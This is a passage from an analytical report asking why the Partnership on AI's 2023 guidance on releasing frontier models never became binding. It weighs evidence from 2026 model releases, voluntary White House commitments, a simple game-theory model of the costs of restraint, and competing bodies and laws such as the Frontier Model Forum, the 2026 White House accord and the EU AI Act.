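Comparing partners with other companies does not reveal much influence either. The developer that withheld the most, Anthropic, is not a partner, although one would expect partners to be the most restrictive if membership made developers more careful. Amazon, a founding partner, published a model that was further behind the closed models than Moonshot's was, perhaps out of caution or perhaps because it had no better model to publish. Seven releases from five companies are too few to separate the effect of membership from that of market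 position.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 never mention the Partnership. They refer instead to the companies' own safety policies and tests, and to the government. The announcements are long and were written partly to persuade officials and customers that the companies were behaving responsibly, so a respected outside standard would have been useful to cite. The companies may still have followed the Partnership's guidance without naming it.

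After the June order, Anthropic also found that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other participants in Project Glasswing. As outlined in Anthropic's announcement, the draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to use
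- how easily other people could discover it

The Partnership exists largely to write shared standards for AI companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all partners. But they worked on this standard through a cybersecurity programme run by a company that is not a partner. The Partnership may have been too slow for a problem that had just cost Anthropic 19 days of sales, and it has few specialists in jailbreaks.

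Evidence of influence would look more like the video company D-ID's account of the Partnership's synthetic media framework, in which the company named the framework and described what it did because of it. A developer might publish a release plan that it had changed after reading the guidance, or a former employee might describe a meeting where someone cited it. The most convincing case would be a company that withheld a frontier model's weights on the Partnership's advice despite good commercial reasons to publish them. None of the seven releases is such a case.

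GPT-5.6 does offer this kind of evidence, but for the government's influence. OpenAI had planned a general launch and changed the plan within days of receiving a government request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. This is more direct evidence of influence than a match between OpenAI's conduct and what officials wanted.

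The guidance probably had little direct effect on any of the seven releases, though some influence is possible. The people who discussed staged release and external testing in the working group went back to their companies, and a few of them may have argued for better tests before a launch. The most likely example of influence is OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before releasing it, which closely resembles a practice on the Partnership's list. But OpenAI's own safety policy already required it to measure dangerous capabilities, and its choice of licence suggests that it was not following the list.

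## Why the guidance never became a binding limit on release

The Partnership on AI did not set out to write a rule that could stop a release. It called the 2023 guidelines a "normative baseline" that would complement regulation without replacing it. It also said they were not a comprehensive set of instructions, and that it hoped they would prompt others to write more specific guidance. In the meantime, companies, governments and civil society groups could use them to coordinate what they expected of one another.

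This explains why the guidance was not binding in October 2023, but not why it didn't become binding over the next three years. Voluntary guidance sometimes becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract, a funder requires compliance, or a legislature copies its wording. Tech Monitor describes the shift from "soft law", meaning expectations that governments do not directly enforce, to "hard law" as a fairly familiar path for new technologies. The advice to delay open releases of frontier models does not seem to have made that shift. Possible reasons are the text itself, the Partnership's reliance on agreement among its members, the drawbacks of restraint, and the other bodies that companies and governments turned to instead.

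### A text without a trigger or a penalty

The guidance lacks all four features of a binding limit: a defined trigger, a commitment, monitoring and a penalty. Their absence only partly explains why the guidance never became binding, because the Partnership chose to write it this way.

The Partnership on AI could have given its guidance some of the missing features of a binding limit without any legal power. For example, it could have asked developers to commit publicly to the guidance, as supporters of its synthetic media framework did, and named companies that broke their commitments.

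Few voluntary AI programmes have much stronger enforcement. Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 of them, published between 2001 and 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30% publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that figure is generous, because it includes weak mechanisms. OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, an article about the same database, counts staff training, internal procedures and support from senior executives, as well as stronger mechanisms such as third-party verification. A company could train every employee in its AI principles without limiting what it releases.

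Only 12 of the 634 programmes (fewer than 2%) were voluntary moratoriums or bans, the category most like a limit on release, while 54% were recommendations or strategies. By these standards, the Partnership's guidance was typical.

The database's coverage ends before either of the Partnership's documents was published, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 laws, policies and other instruments. The study counts a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers. Only 32 recommendations qualified, making up 8% of what the study calls positive provisions. The study also found 94 requirements that used the word "must", most of them outside hard law.

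A recommendation from a regulator can carry more weight than a requirement from an organisation that cannot punish anyone, so the soft wording of the frontier advice ("err towards", "may become viable") may not have been the main reason it never became binding. Firmer wording would have made it easier to criticise a company for ignoring the advice, but it would not have helped anyone stop the company from doing so.

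### What a signed commitment would have added

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red teaming, security and public reporting. These commitments are the best evidence of what companies do with a pledge. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

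Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They used the exact wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched the companies' own public documents for evidence, partly with an AI search tool. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

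| What Wang and colleagues scored | Average across 16 companies |
|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 53.3% |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Securing unreleased model weights | 17% |
| Sharing information with the government (one indicator) | 12.5% |

OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%, although Apple had been a signatory for only about five months. The average for labelling is high partly because companies that make no audio or images received full marks. Eleven companies scored zero on securing weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for securing weights as 22.9% in one place, but the company scores they describe average about 17%.

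These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company may have done more than its score suggests, even if it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments involved reporting to the public, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. But the researchers were also fairly lenient. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

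The study also doesn't show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Pratt and Tanjaya similarly found that companies made progress on the Partnership's documentation guidelines mainly when they had a business reason.

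The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones be precise, suit each company's role and allow the public to check them. If the Partnership had collected signatures for its guidance without taking these steps, the results would probably have been similarly patchy. Signatures would still have achieved more than the guidance did without them, because researchers could have scored the signatories against their promises.

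None of the companies' eight commitments obliged them to withhold a model. The commitment on weights was to prevent theft of weights that a company had chosen to keep private, so Meta could publish Llama without breaking it. The July version applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which shifts as models improve, much like the Partnership's definition. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. This change would have brought in developers a few months behind the leaders, whom the July wording never covered.

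The Partnership was unlikely to get a release limit from its own members if the White House could not get one from these companies or did not try to.

### Agreement among members with opposed interests

The Partnership brings together companies that sell AI and groups that campaign against some of its uses. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020, about a year after joining in the hope of influencing companies. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking and that it had seen no change in member companies' attitudes. It also wrote that a "lack of consensus and radically differing views between stakeholders" had led to documents it could not use.

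Access Now wanted red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and objected to approaches based on ethics or on weighing risks. VentureBeat reported that the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans on facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the technology's best-known vendors. The Partnership published an educational resource on facial recognition and took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

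Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that reaching consensus among such different members takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some incremental changes, and pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection contest. She also thought the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chooses its subjects case by case, according to where it can have the most effect.

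Her request for patience was reasonable for such a young organisation. Her examples are weaker, because entering a contest does not require a company to give up a product, and nobody can check a change at an unnamed company. But Access Now's letter is also limited evidence, because it describes one member's experience over one year and predates both of the Partnership's documents on release.

The Partnership seems to have been able to agree on restrictive advice when it wanted to. It opposed the use of algorithms to help decide who stays in jail before trial, though this probably hurt its corporate members less than a ban on facial recognition would have. The Partnership says that partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate" its decisions, so a single company should not have been able to veto a recommendation. In 2023 it advised against the immediate open release of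 frontier models even though Meta, which had the most to lose from that advice, was in the working group.

Meta's presence may still have softened the wording. Minutes or early drafts from the summer of 2023 would settle this. Opposed members can still make a formal commitment, as technology companies and news organisations did when they joined the synthetic media framework.

The dispute over model weights also divides companies from civil society less neatly than facial recognition did. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the open letter defending openness, while some of the companies that keep their best models private would lose little from a limit on open releases. The Partnership might therefore have failed to agree on a limit even without corporate members. The need for consensus probably explains some of the guidance's vagueness, but less than Access Now's letter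 suggests.

### The price of holding back

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who worked on the database of 634 programmes, told Tech Monitor that organisations will abandon a programme if they do not think enforcing it is in their interest. This could happen even when every company would prefer a cautious industry.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each trained a frontier model. Each can publish the weights now or hold them until it has better safeguards. The invented numbers below represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and the risk of a disaster. Higher numbers are better.

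| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by releasing and 4 by holding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held. Advice to hold does not change this outcome, because both developers may already agree that holding would be better for everyone.

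A gains exactly 1 by releasing, whether or not B releases, so any penalty larger than 1 makes holding the better option. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets 3.5 by releasing alone, less than the 4 from holding, and 0.5 by releasing alongside B, less than the 1 from holding. Both developers then hold and get 4 each, and neither pays the penalty.

The penalty has to be larger if a breach may go unpunished. If the chance of enforcement is only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect on a developer that weighs the average outcome. An open release is easy to spot, so the main uncertainties would be whether the model met the definition of a frontier model and whether anyone was willing to act.

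A voluntary norm might also survive without a penalty if the developers expect to face the same choice with each new model. Suppose each developer holds back its model for as long as the other does, but after one breach both release every time. A developer that breaks the pattern gains 1 once, then loses 2 in every later round because it gets 2 instead of 4. The expected loss is larger than the gain if the chance of another round is always better than one in three.

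A binding rule is much less likely to win support when one developer stays outside it. Suppose C, which has not agreed to the rule and faces no penalty, always publishes its weights, and that A and B each get 1 if they withhold theirs and 2 if they release them. A penalty of 1.5 still makes A and B withhold, because releasing would leave them with 0.5. But the rule now leaves them with 1 each instead of 2, whereas before C arrived it had doubled their payoff from 2 to 4. Members that would once have voted for the rule now have a reason to vote against it or to leave, which is easy if the body that made the rule is voluntary.

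DeepSeek and Moonshot are examples of developers like C. In practice, C needs time to catch up, so A and B can still gain something by delaying release until it does.

The example fits some companies better than others. For a leading developer that makes money by selling access to its model, releasing alone might be worth 3 rather than 5. If A and B are both in this position, neither gains by releasing while the other holds, and a promise with no penalty for breaking it might be enough to reassure them both.

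OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have lost very little in 2023 by publicly promising not to publish frontier weights, yet neither made that promise to the Partnership. The cost of restraint is a better explanation for companies that compete through openness, as Meta did with Llama. It also applies to restrictions on hosted models, where the developer loses sales directly, as Anthropic did when the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. But nobody has measured these payoffs, and the example can show only that the explanation is coherent.

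A and B could in principle agree to hold back their models. But antitrust authorities may scrutinize rivals that agree to keep products off the market, and the Partnership's members had some reason to be careful. In 2020 an antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all members, were monopolies. Around then, Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. No evidence has turned up that antitrust worries influenced the Partnership's advice on releases, so this explanation is a guess.

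### Other places to make promises

Three months before the Partnership published its guidance, four leading developers had launched their own industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to identify best practices, support safety research and share information with governments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* reports that members had to have a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint initiatives. The Forum's founders also said they were willing to support the Partnership on AI's work.

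The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study of the White House commitments, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have contributed to these scores, since it published technical reports meant to help with such commitments. But its members were also the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write and publish safety documents. Because the Forum includes only companies, it avoids arguments with groups like Access Now, but it also misses anything those groups might have noticed.

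Governments then began to collect promises from the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
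- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Partnership, signed a safety pledge at the White House but had apparently signed nothing similar for the Partnership's guidance. Amazon and Microsoft, which helped found the Partnership, did not sign the pledge.

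According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling the companies to police themselves, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord is stronger than the Partnership's guidance in that it has named signatories and outsiders will examine what they do. But it creates no legal requirement, and neither its four layers nor the December dates make a release depend on passing an audit. The board committee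 is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, and a determined committee might delay a launch, but it would be acting as part of the company.

The table compares these venues with the laws and government powers that now apply to some of the same models.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership guidance, 2023 | Start with restricted access for frontier models | Only the developer |
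| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Share practices and research | Only the developer |
| Company safety frameworks | Add protections when a model reaches a dangerous capability | Only the developer, under rules it can rewrite |
| EU code of practice, 2025, with the AI Act behind it | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | The European Commission, for the EU market |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Only the developer, though the state can seek fines |
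| White House accord, 2026 | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Only the developer |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Obey the particular order | The US government |

The code of practice is voluntary, so the power in the European row comes from the AI Act. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that does not comply. This power works for hosted models, but it works for open models only if the Commission acts before or very soon after release.

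California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty if they do not. A company whose framework ruled out releasing certain models would therefore risk a penalty if it released one. This gives companies' promises some force, but it may also encourage them to promise less.

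Competition from these other bodies helps explain why nobody made the Partnership's text binding. A legislator or company executive who wanted a stronger commitment had other documents to work with, often with better-known names attached. But competition cannot fully explain why the guidance stayed voluntary. Most of the other bodies cannot stop a release either, and the Forum and the first White House commitments came before the guidance, so companies did not abandon the Partnership for them.

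Governments can also give companies more reasons to comply than the Partnership, which could offer developers little beyond a better reputation. The OECD article describes three reasons why organisations comply with voluntary programmes: to avoid stricter law, to protect their reputation, and to obtain something they need, such as insurance, grants or publication in a leading journal. Video-game publishers, for example, created their own age ratings to avoid government regulation. The signatories of the White House accord have a similar motive, because the accord mentions that its measures may one day become law.

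Developers may now be looking for something stronger than a pledge but weaker than a law. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came up with the idea of a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. That authority can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, largely because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. An AI body without similar legal backing would have the same problem as the Partnership, because a developer that disliked a decision could leave.

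### The case for voluntary guidance

Speed is the usual argument for voluntary norms. In the Carnegie Council interview *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gary Marchant of Arizona State University said that organisations can adopt soft law very quickly and revise it as they go, while regulation must go through many steps. The Partnership's experience supports his claim about soft law. It held its first workshop on the guidance in April 2023 and published a usable draft that October, 21 months before the EU published its code of practice.

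The second half of the argument, that guidance is useful because it can be revised quickly, is less convincing here because the Partnership left its original lists unchanged.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that soft law on AI has developed far faster than hard law and is much more plentiful, and cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards. This speed has also produced many efforts that overlap or compete. A small developer that wants to behave well has to decide which to follow, while a large one can choose whichever suits it.

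Voluntary commitments can be durable, though. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed requirements on developers. Seventeen months later, he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments companies made to the Biden White House were never undone. Unlike the executive order, those commitments did not depend on who was in office.

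The Partnership's guidance has also been public from the start. The Trump administration kept its framework for reviewing frontier models confidential, and in September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it. They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework must be public and that the government should develop it transparently. Anyone can read the Partnership's 22 guidelines and complain that a company has fallen short of them, but critics cannot do the same with the confidential framework, even though developers may have to obey it.

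Voluntary norms can also spread useful practices. Several groups copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 without being required to, and other conferences adopted much of the NeurIPS checklist. These practices took relatively little effort, and people could copy them without first agreeing on what counts as dangerous. External testing and incident reporting are similar, so the Partnership may have had more success with these than with its advice to withhold weights. However, companies also had their own reasons to adopt them.

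Legislators also need definitions and categories, which a voluntary document can supply before a law exists. The Partnership on AI offered its guidance to the drafters of the EU code for this purpose. Its distinction between hosted and downloadable models would be useful in almost any law on the subject, because the remedies available for each are so different. The advice on frontier models would need much more work before a legislature could use it, because it leaves so much to the developer.
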